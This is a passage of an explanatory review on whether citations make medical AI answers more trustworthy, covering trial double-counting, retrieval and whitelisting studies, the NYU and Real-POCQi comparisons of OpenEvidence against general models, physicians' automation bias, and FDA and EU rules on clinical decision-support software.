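Agreement between sources can be as misleading as conflict. Suppose a trial of corvaxaban enrolled 6,000 patients. A systematic review combines it with a smaller trial of 1,000, and a guideline bases its recommendation on the review. An answer that cites all three seems to have three separate sources of support, but all the evidence comes from the same 7,000 patients, 6,000 of them from one trial. A serious flaw in that trial would affect all three citations.

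Counting a trial twice also makes its result look more precise. Suppose the trial found 10 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 22 fewer to 2 more. The interval extends 12 either side of the estimate and includes no benefit. If someone pools k reports of the same result as if they were independent trials,

apparent margin = true margin / √k

With two reports, the margin shrinks from 12 to about 8.5, and the interval runs from 18.5 fewer to 1.5 fewer. The drug now appears to prevent strokes, although the second report adds no new patients.

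The *Cochrane Handbook*, a widely used manual for systematic reviews, tells reviewers to link all the reports of one study and treat them as a single study. In October 2026, Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested whether language models do the same, in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. One of their cases concerns erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine. The researchers first give the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then add either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of ARISE, a separate trial.

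When asked directly which of the two additions came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But in a separate task, when assessing the combined evidence for the claim that erenumab works, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It did the same for an asthma drug and a class of kidney disease drugs, for a total of 15 out of 15 attempts.

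In control cases with an exact repeat or no new evidence, GPT-5.5 gave no extra credit. It also ignored favourable results from the wrong kind of patient and took account of results that challenged the claim. It had difficulty when a new paper reported on patients from an earlier study. Such a paper has a different title, different authors and often a different outcome, and it can add useful detail without adding a second study.

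Krishna and colleagues then labelled each report with its trial and told the models to combine evidence by trial. In two further cases, GPT-5.5's false credit fell from four attempts in five to none, and it still credited the trials that were independent. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the mistake every time. The results show that a model can have the information that two papers share a trial and fail to use it when weighing the evidence. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary answers, because the researchers chose the cases to isolate the problem, and only five of the 14 tested it on its own.

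Source tiers can build the same mistake into a system. In HEG-TKG, the later STRIVE analysis would count as a second paper and raise a bronze fact to silver. Trial registration numbers could prevent many of these errors because software can match them without relying on the model, but some papers don't give one.

### Why guidelines may still deserve first place

A system that didn't rely on guidelines would have to weigh the trials itself and could, among other errors, count the same trial twice when several papers report it. A panel that starts from a proper systematic review has already linked reports of the same trial, looked for missing studies and assessed the risk of bias. It has also decided how many serious bleeds are acceptable to prevent a stroke, a judgement that a model would otherwise make without stating it.

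The process can be thorough. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes how ACIP worked before 2025. Its experts met monthly for one to two years before regulators licensed a vaccine, and reviewed data from health departments, insurers, universities and manufacturers. Representatives of doctors' and nurses' organisations took part. Once regulators licensed the vaccine, the panel had to make its recommendations at its next public meeting.

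People can also challenge a panel's members, votes and methods. The medical societies that sued over the new ACIP could identify who had joined it and which law governed its membership. January AI keeps Mirror's ranking rules secret, so a doctor who thinks the system has weighed two trials badly has much less information to support a challenge.

These are good reasons to trust a guideline that a panel produced in this way, but much weaker ones for trusting everything with "guideline" in its title. A designer could have the system rank a guideline first only if it is current, rests on a systematic review and doesn't conflict with one from a comparable body. A recent, well-conducted review would then outrank an old consensus statement. For the four-year-old's flu vaccine, no document would automatically come first, and the system would have to show the doctor the disagreement.

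## Whether better-sourced answers are more often correct

A system can cite a current, carefully made guideline and still give the wrong answer, as Mirror almost certainly did in the sample of exam answers whose citations all passed review. Citations could still be a useful sign if answers with good sources were right more often than answers without them. The cleanest way to test this is to change one system's sources while keeping its model and instructions the same. Comparisons between products are harder to interpret, and two that appeared in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

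### Limiting the search to one society's websites

Some AI search tools let users restrict a search to chosen websites, which is called whitelisting. A team at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf tested it in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025). They asked three versions of the search engine Perplexity 130 neurology questions, half about facts and half about a described patient. Each version answered every question four times searching the whole web and four times searching only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN) and its journals. OpenEvidence answered the same questions. Neurologists rated the 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong, without knowing which system had produced each one.

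| Version | Correct, whole web | Correct, AAN sites only | Faulty answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | 45% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | 39% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | 42% |

The last column counts both inaccurate and wrong answers as faulty. OpenEvidence got 82.5% right, not significantly different from the scores of the two stronger versions with whitelisting.

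Whitelisting cut Sonar's share of wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7%, but hardly changed that share for the other two versions. Most of their gain came from answers that had been incomplete or had minor errors, so the better sources seem to have fixed details more often than mistaken recommendations.

The team also checked whether answers that cited the AAN or its journals got better ratings. Such a citation multiplied the odds of a better rating by 2.18 for Sonar and by 6.85 for Sonar-Pro. If an answer without the citation had a 50% chance of being correct, these odds ratios would raise the chance to about 69% for Sonar and 87% for Sonar-Pro. Citing at least one news site, blog or general health portal halved the odds for Sonar, which would lower a 50% chance to 33%. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither type of source made a significant difference.

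These odds ratios could be misleading, because a question with a clear AAN recommendation may be easier both to answer and to find a page for. The whitelisting results avoid this problem, since each version answered the same questions with and without whitelisting.

Both results have a more serious problem, which is that the researchers wrote the questions from AAN guidelines and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with them. Whitelisting therefore directed each system towards the source of the correct answers. An earlier GPT-4o system that could consult only the relevant AAN guidelines had scored within a point or two of the best whitelisted versions, roughly as one would expect if the benefit came mainly from reaching the right document. The results don't show that guidelines make answers more accurate by an independent standard. The team could have separated the effect of using good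 sources from the effect of using the documents behind the questions by limiting the search to a European neurology society instead. If scores had risen nearly as much, the benefit would have come from good sources in general.

### True statements with irrelevant citations

Kim and colleagues largely avoided this circularity in their study of medical retrieval because the standard came from experts' answers, not the documents the system searched. Half of their 200 questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The team broke the expert answers into 1,924 essential facts. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements about the passages, the citations and the models' statements.

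The search was poor. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained any of the essential facts for their question, and for 31% of questions none of the 16 passages did. The models filtered out some of the irrelevant passages, but most of the retrieved passages they cited were still irrelevant. The relevant share was 41.3% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Statements with relevant citations were more often true, but for GPT-4o the difference was small.

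| Model | True, relevant passage cited | True, irrelevant passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 85.3% |

When a citation led to an irrelevant passage, the statement it was attached to was still usually true. It was false about one time in 20 for GPT-4o and about one time in seven for Llama. These figures probably understate the value of a citation that supports its statement, because the experts judged whether a passage was relevant to the question rather than whether it supported the statement. A passage with no essential fact could still have supported a minor detail.

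Retrieval also slightly lowered the share of responses that the experts judged factual, from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. So although cited statements were more often true when their citations were relevant, both models were more accurate without retrieval.

Better searching removed much of this problem. Kim and colleagues had the system rewrite its search queries and trained a filter to discard irrelevant passages. On 2,374 exam questions, all nine models did better on average with the improved retrieval than with ordinary retrieval. But the gains over using no retrieval were generally smaller for stronger models, and the two best models gained nothing.

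### The same models with and without a guideline

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions based on a German guideline for mouth cancer. The models answered from memory, then again with five retrieved passages from the guideline. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and marked hallucinations, meaning claims that were invented or contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

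| Model | Gain in accuracy score | Answers with hallucinations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.94 | 36%, 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.86 | 64%, 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 | 58%, 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 (not significant) | 26%, 2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (not significant) | 28%, 4% |

Longer answers don't explain the improvement, because retrieval cut the average length from 484 words to 264.

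The team had wanted human experts to provide the main evidence. They removed the citations so that three surgeons could rate the answers without knowing which had used the guideline, but when asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time. Their ratings showed almost the same average gain as the automatic judge's (0.61 against 0.64), but both could be biased in the same direction, since the team had checked the judge against those surgeons.

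The hallucination figures also depend heavily on how strict the checker is. In an earlier round with a very similar definition, experts found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers, compared with 7.3% of answers from a version of GPT-5 that had the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues say that the later figures replace these. The later figures do come from a better design, but the change from 1.3% to 36% for the same model is too large to disregard.

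This test is circular too, because the reference answers came from the guideline. Seventeen of the 50 questions were about the grade of a recommendation or its evidence, which a model without the document could give only from its training or by chance. The results are good evidence that retrieval helps a model report a guideline's content, but weaker evidence about treating patients, since only five questions described a realistic case.

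### Whether sources matter less in stronger models

These studies seem to suggest that citations become a weaker sign of correctness as models improve. AAN citations made no significant difference for the reasoning version of Perplexity, relevant citations mattered less for GPT-4o than for Llama, and a guideline raised GPT-5's accuracy less than Mistral's. The obvious explanation is that a strong model can already answer most of the questions correctly, so a good source adds little and a bad one does less damage.

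Some of the pattern is arithmetic, though. If good sources removed 40% of a model's errors, a model that was right 60% of the time would rise to 76%, a gain of 16 points. A model that was right 95% of the time would rise to 97%, a gain of only two points, even though the sources were equally useful to it.

The whitelisting results are similar. Sonar gained more than twice as many points as the other versions, but whitelisting removed a similar share of the faulty answers from all three. In the German test, retrieval removed between 86% and 94% of the hallucinations from every model, including GPT-5. Only Kim and colleagues' results show a clear decline in relative terms. Statements with relevant citations had a 59% lower error rate than those with irrelevant ones in Llama, and a 40% lower rate in GPT-4o.

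The Perplexity odds ratios are also weak evidence for a steady decline. Sonar and Sonar-Pro used the same underlying model, and the main difference was that Sonar-Pro could read more material at once. Sonar-Pro, the better of the two, had the larger odds ratio. The lack of a significant result for the reasoning version doesn't prove that sources made no difference. GPT-5's gain of 0.30 in the German test was also not significant, but its 95% confidence interval, from −0.07 to 0.66, includes effects as large as the average for all five models.

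The age of the material also matters. The German guideline dates from March 2021, so GPT-5 had probably learned much of its content in training, but it could not have learned a dose that changed last month. For well-known medicine, a citation to a good guideline therefore probably adds only a little to the chance that a strong model's answer is correct. It probably adds more for new recommendations, though none of these studies tested those separately.

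### Two tests of clinical tools against general models

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, reported in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026 that two clinical tools scored below general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on three sets of questions. The tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the publisher of the medical reference work UpToDate. If curated medical sources made a large difference, one would expect the clinical tools to have scored higher. Later that month, Feng and colleagues reported that physicians preferred OpenEvidence on Real-POCQi, their set of real questions from OpenEvidence users.

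| | NYU study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, which clinicians had put to NYU's internal GPT | 620, which physicians had put to OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Graders | 12 US physicians | 149 US physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Scored each answer from 1 to 4 | Chose between two answers |
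| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | API |
| Preferred | General models | OpenEvidence |

Both teams turned on web search for the general models, so all the systems could consult sources. The comparison was therefore mainly between curated medical literature and the open web, though the products also differed in many other ways.

### What the NYU graders found

The NYU study also used 500 multiple-choice US licensing exam questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench. The team added the 100 real questions after reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on the public tests. They then agreed with a reviewer that the physicians' scores on the real questions should be the main evidence, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*.

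On the real questions, Gemini averaged 3.62 out of 4, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. The summaries above Google's search results, which the team added as a baseline, averaged 3.27. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, which may have lowered its score.

All 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement on individual answers was between 0.10 and 0.20, although most disagreements were by a single point. The overall ranking is therefore much more reliable than any one score.

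The graders found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or hallucinations. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84, and the NYU team concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. That conclusion is only partly convincing. If the overall score is a plain average of the four categories, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three categories (correctness, completeness and safety), still below every general model's overall score. In their notes on low-scoring answers, graders also identified 12 omissions of safety-critical information by OpenEvidence, more than for any other system. But the notes were optional, and the team categorized them only afterwards.

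The NYU team's method of collecting answers may have contributed to the clarity problem. The team had to type each question into OpenEvidence's website by hand, whereas Feng and colleagues used an API to avoid the formatting errors and cut-off text that copying from the website can cause. A reviewer suggested making the answers similar in length or format, but the NYU team declined because layout is part of what a doctor gets from a product. That reason is fair as long as the copied text looked the way it does on the website.

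The study did not assess citation quality, which the team acknowledged after a reviewer raised the issue. If OpenEvidence had the best references of the six systems, the results would not reflect that.

### What hiding the citations changed

In Real-POCQi, Feng and colleagues measured preference with a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system's win difference would be 100% if physicians always preferred it and −100% if they never did. Two-thirds of the physicians, chosen at random, saw only the text of the answers. In this group, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 24.7%, compared with −1.5% for Claude, −2.1% for Gemini and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. Many of these preferences were mild. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's win difference fell to 9.6%.

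The other third also saw the citations, and OpenEvidence's lead grew in every category.

| Category | OpenEvidence, text only | OpenEvidence, text and citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7% | 35.7% |
| Clinical utility | 29.6% | 46.2% |
| Source quality | 38.8% | 59.3% |
| Completeness | 30.9% | 51.6% |
| Verifiability | 26.2% | 59.7% |

The rise in verifiability makes sense, because an answer is easier to check when its references are visible. The rise in completeness is harder to justify, because references don't add any advice to the text. The citations may have made the answers look more thorough. Some physicians may have opened the sources and found that OpenEvidence was right, but the median comparison took 127 seconds, hardly enough time to read two answers and check their references.

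They may also have revealed which system was which. Just over half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised its style of referencing. Because of this risk, Feng and colleagues made the text-only results their main analysis. Chance could also explain part of the change, because the two groups contained different physicians, 100 in one and 49 in the other.

For the text-only score for source quality, physicians judged which answer had the more authoritative sources without seeing a reference list. They had only the text, which sometimes names a guideline or a medical society, so OpenEvidence's 38.8% measures how well-sourced its answers sounded.

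Answer length explains some of the results, but not OpenEvidence's lead. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its win difference for accuracy was −23.2% when its answer was shorter and 2.1% when it was longer. OpenEvidence's win difference was 17.2% even when its answer was shorter.

All these figures are relative. A physician can prefer the better of two wrong answers, so a win difference for accuracy doesn't show how often OpenEvidence was correct. The published data could help show whether physicians prefer answers with better sources, because anyone can sort OpenEvidence's answers by whether they cite a relevant guideline and compare how often each group won.

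### The dispute

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for the NYU paper's retraction and a public apology. The company accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for an API to power a competing product and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it declined. The researchers submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, but that date is little help in judging the accusation without the date of the API request. Oermann stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

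OpenEvidence was much more directly involved in Real-POCQi. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. The company supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, emailed the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which.

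The survey went to 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed it. Physicians who like AI tools may have been more willing to take part, though this wouldn't necessarily favour one tool over another. Physicians without OpenEvidence accounts also preferred its answers, though their margin for accuracy was smaller (22.6% against 33.8% among account holders).

OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected that the general models had the answers to the public tests in their training data. The criticism is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench but doesn't apply to NYU's 100 private questions. The company has also been inconsistent about MedQA. In July, Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would not give researchers API access for multiple-choice tests. In September, the company released three new models for clinicians and announced that its Darwin model had achieved the first perfect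 score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The versions that physicians compared in June are therefore out of date.

Another objection to HealthBench is that language models mark the answers. The chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner argued that they tend to favour models like themselves. Real-POCQi offers some support for this, because GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when judging. But the model judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so automatic marking doesn't always put a general model first.

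UpToDate also called NYU's sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The NYU team had published its scoring guide and some example questions, but not the full set. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check their work more easily, even though the company had more influence over their study.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the difference in results could come from the questions, the graders or the scoring method. The questions are especially suspect, because each team took them from users of one of the competing types of system and found that type better. Doctors may learn which questions a tool answers well and use it for those. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's questions were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. That may be true on average, but the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues published are all one sentence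 or shorter.

The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench and still reached different results. In the NYU study, language models scored the answers and the general models won, whereas in the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians compared the answers and OpenEvidence won by 14.1% on accuracy. The versions tested also differed. For the public tests, the NYU team queried the clinical tools between September and November 2025 but the general models in February 2026, so the general models had several more months of development.

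### Severe errors in a third comparison

The clinical tools did better in a third test. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a set of 100 cases from real requests that doctors had sent to specialists. (This is not the Wu team behind SourceCheckup.) Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. In results from July 2026, following the advice of four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models and 37% for doing nothing.

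The method has advantages over the two June studies. The questions didn't come from users of any competing system, and the specialists defined good and bad actions in advance, so the scores don't depend on which answer a grader liked. The main comparison didn't include UpToDate's product. OpenEvidence and other companies agreed to API access after the team had published sample cases. The models' scores on the public and private cases were closely related, so it's unlikely that any model gained much from seeing the samples.

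The team also tested some clinical products by hand through their websites. Every product with both results scored lower by hand than through the API. The tests took place on different dates, so updates may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that the NYU study could have underestimated OpenEvidence by using its website.

Wu and colleagues also found that prompts encouraging complete recommendations improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, although the latter stayed ahead. A hospital that compared products with a single prompt could easily mistake the effect of the prompt's wording for the effect of better sources. Rankings can also change within one test, as OpenEvidence's did on Med Evidence Bench.

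The four clinical tools all retrieve medical literature, so their results fit the idea that good sources make answers safer. But they also differ from the general models in their instructions, their design and the kind of answer they are built to give, and the test can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of retrieval. More than 80% of the severe errors across all systems were omissions, which a doctor can't find by checking citations.

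## How clinicians and regulators rely on citations

The usual defence of cited AI answers is that a doctor can check them. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* (2026) recommends tools that cite sources, gives OpenEvidence as an example, and adds that physicians are responsible for vetting those sources. According to the librarians' review *OpenEvidence*, the company's chief executive describes the product as a search engine that provides sources for every query, not an "answer engine".

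For a citation to protect a patient in this way, the doctor has to open the source, find the time to read it, notice that it doesn't support the answer, and reject the answer. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but most of the evidence on opening sources comes from studies of the general public.

### Trust without checking

If people trusted citations only after checking them, an irrelevant citation would not make a system more credible. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In their study, 303 online participants put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, and others got pages chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions.

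Citations raised trust even when they were random, though random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, and those who did so with random citations gave an average rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Looking at the address therefore seems to remove the unearned trust, although people who look may be more sceptical to begin with.

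Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 adults representative of the US population. They showed people AI search summaries with or without reference links, some of them broken or fictitious. Links raised trust by about the same amount whether or not they were valid. But the effect was not significant for either the vaccine schedule question or the universal healthcare question, so the evidence is weaker for health than for search in general.

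Neither experiment tested clinicians. The closest evidence is a study by Feng and colleagues, in which physicians favoured OpenEvidence by a wider margin when they could see the citations, but that study did not include irrelevant citations.

### Opening the source

Three studies measured how often members of the public check a citation.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
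| Pew Research Center | Clicking a link in a Google AI summary | 1% of visits to pages with a summary |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Clicking a source | 26% of answers with sources |

Pew Research Center's study used March 2025 browsing data from 900 US adults. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes the study's 1% figure. Google objected that the searches were unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Many everyday searches also don't need checking.

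The highest rate comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim team that studied medical retrieval). The 308 participants received difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system, and half of the answers were wrong. Even then, 189 of them never clicked a source.

A doctor has more at stake than someone looking up a fact, but usually less time. No published study appears to report how often clinicians open the sources in an AI answer. Companies such as OpenEvidence could presumably measure this from their logs.

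In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. When the AI was wrong, only 37.0% of those who clicked reached the right answer, though that was more than the 24.2% of those who had sources and didn't click. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so many people either missed the relevant information or didn't act on it.

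Sources also helped less when the AI explained its answer, as medical systems nearly always do. Adding sources raised the share of people who overcame a wrong AI answer from 21.8% to 31.8% when the AI gave no explanation, but only from 17.2% to 23.1% when it gave one.

Ahmed and colleagues estimate that tracing a reference such as "Wolfe et al., 2016" takes two to five minutes, because a PubMed search for it returns more than 600 results. A direct link avoids the search, but the doctor may still have to find the relevant passage in a hundred-page guideline. One remedy is to quote that passage beside each claim. *Verifiable by Construction* tests fourteen models on this task with heart and diabetes guidelines, and finds that the quotations often do not support every detail of the claim. A quotation that confirmed a dose but left out a condition could mislead a doctor who read nothing else.

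### When physicians read the sources

The most direct test of the whole argument is a study of 46 physicians from 21 countries. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook. Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions in the same order of steps:

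1. The physician answered alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, and rated whether each passage supported it.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

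Their judgements of the citations were informative. For 192 questions, three physicians rated the same citations, and the published percentages imply the following counts.

| Majority view of the citations | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 143 | 11 |
| None supports the answer | 25 | 13 |

If a hospital used this judgement to distrust every answer without a supportive citation, it would catch 13 of the 24 wrong answers but wrongly flag 25 correct ones. Reading the sources would therefore expose some errors but miss nearly half of the wrong answers.

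CORA's wrong answers are more dangerous when physicians think a citation supports them. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

This doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. They rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and any who had already begun to doubt their own answers may have read the passages more generously. The study also didn't include a version of CORA without citations. The numbers are small, though the difference is very large.

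A source can support an answer and still be out of date or wrong for the patient, so a physician could correctly judge that a passage supports the answer and still be misled. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer.

Citations gave no visible help when the physician and CORA were both wrong. In the 44 such decisions inferred from the counts, no physician changed to the right answer. A doctor who already agrees with an answer has little reason to open its sources. The same problem could be common in practice, since the review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found that the platform often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them.

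Checking was easier in the study than it would be in a clinic. Physicians had to rate every passage, no question had more than five, and software highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. Seeing a respected name might have made physicians more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Review by a doctor doesn't automatically make a good system safer. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, while physicians who reviewed its answers were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. These were exam-style questions, though, chosen from those for which CORA had rated its evidence as sufficient, and a physician would know far more about a real patient.

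### Wrong advice without citations

Physicians also follow wrong advice when it comes without a source. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

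For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, this group's diagnostic scores were 14 points lower than the other group's. If the three correct recommendations were as helpful as those in the other group, scores on the three flawed cases were about 28 points lower.

Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

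These studies make it hard to attribute all of the deference in the CORA experiment to citations. A citation may add little to the influence of the advice itself, and checking it may at least give the physician a chance to catch the error. To find out, researchers would have to present the same wrong answers with a supportive citation, an irrelevant citation or no citation, assigned at random.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a plain version of OpenAI's o3 model with a version that used tools physicians could verify. Physicians distrusted correct outputs 52.9% of the time with the plain version and 4.6% with the tool-using version. They trusted incorrect outputs at similar rates, 27.4% and 23.9%. This suggests that visible evidence helps mainly when the advice is correct.

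### What US law asks of a source

Whether a doctor can check an answer also affects whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Developers of excluded software don't need the agency's clearance or approval as they might for a device. The software must meet four conditions:

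- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

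FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the previous interpretation, from 2022, argued that some of its restrictions had no basis in the law. The agency issued a revision on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. FDA replaced that version on 29 January.

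In its current, nonbinding text, FDA (2026) recommends that developers identify the sources, make them available to the user, and give the date or version of any guideline. Developers should also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should show what patient information is missing and put the most relevant details first to avoid overloading the reader.

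Two of the agency's examples show that meeting the fourth condition takes more than citing a reference. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure meets it if, among other things, the software identifies the guidelines and describes how the patient's details match their criteria. The guidelines must also contain enough information about how the panel developed them and which studies they are based on. Software that ranks treatments for depression fails that condition because it doesn't provide the full study reports or show which studies most closely match the patient.

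For the 81-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an answer of "10 mg twice daily" with only the title of a 2023 guideline would fall well short of the kidney example. If the system also had to show how her kidney function matched the recommendation, her doctor would be much more likely to notice that the dose was for people with normal kidneys.

Under the FDA's guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as sepsis and stroke alarms, fails the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency also notes that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, increases when people have to act quickly.

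These examples are hard to apply to general question-answering tools, because a doctor can ask the same chatbot about a routine prescription or a collapsing patient. The legal test concerns the use the developer intends for the software, which may differ from how a doctor uses it.

Software that issues a specific treatment directive fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For the woman's dose, this exception depends on whether 10 mg is the only appropriate choice, and the doctor consulted the system because she didn't know whether it was.

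The larger weakness is that users may seldom do the review that software makes possible. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it sets no minimum for how many do. Calling the source a "basis" also implies that it led to the recommendation, which isn't true when the system adds the source afterwards (post-rationalisation). The FDA asks developers to explain their methods, which might reveal this, but it doesn't ask them to test whether the source influenced the recommendation.

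### What EU law asks

The FDA guidance describes how software can avoid regulation as a device, and the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight don't require a doctor to verify each answer. Ahmed and colleagues overstate both when they write that they "mandate independent verification" of AI recommendations.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no exemption like the American one for software that lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations. Software that only retrieves literature is generally not a device. Software that its maker intends to inform decisions about diagnosing or treating individual patients generally falls into class IIa or higher, and an independent body has to assess it before sale, even if it shows its sources.

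The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need such an assessment. Makers must give users enough information to interpret the output, including the system's accuracy and known limits. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias. Neither law specifically requires answers to include citations.

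These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Who should do the checking

The best case for citations is that someone else can check them later, even if the doctor doesn't open them during an appointment. Suppose 2% of a system's answers cite a guideline for a dose that isn't in it. A hospital pharmacist who checked 200 random answers would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of these errors, and could then warn colleagues or ask the company to fix it. Without citations, the pharmacist would have to research every answer from scratch.

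Citations also make corrections easier. When a society withdraws a recommendation, a hospital can search its records for answers that cited the old edition and contact the doctors who received them. If a patient is harmed, the record shows what evidence the doctor had on the screen. Investigators have much less to examine when an answer has no source, although citations can't show everything that influenced the model.

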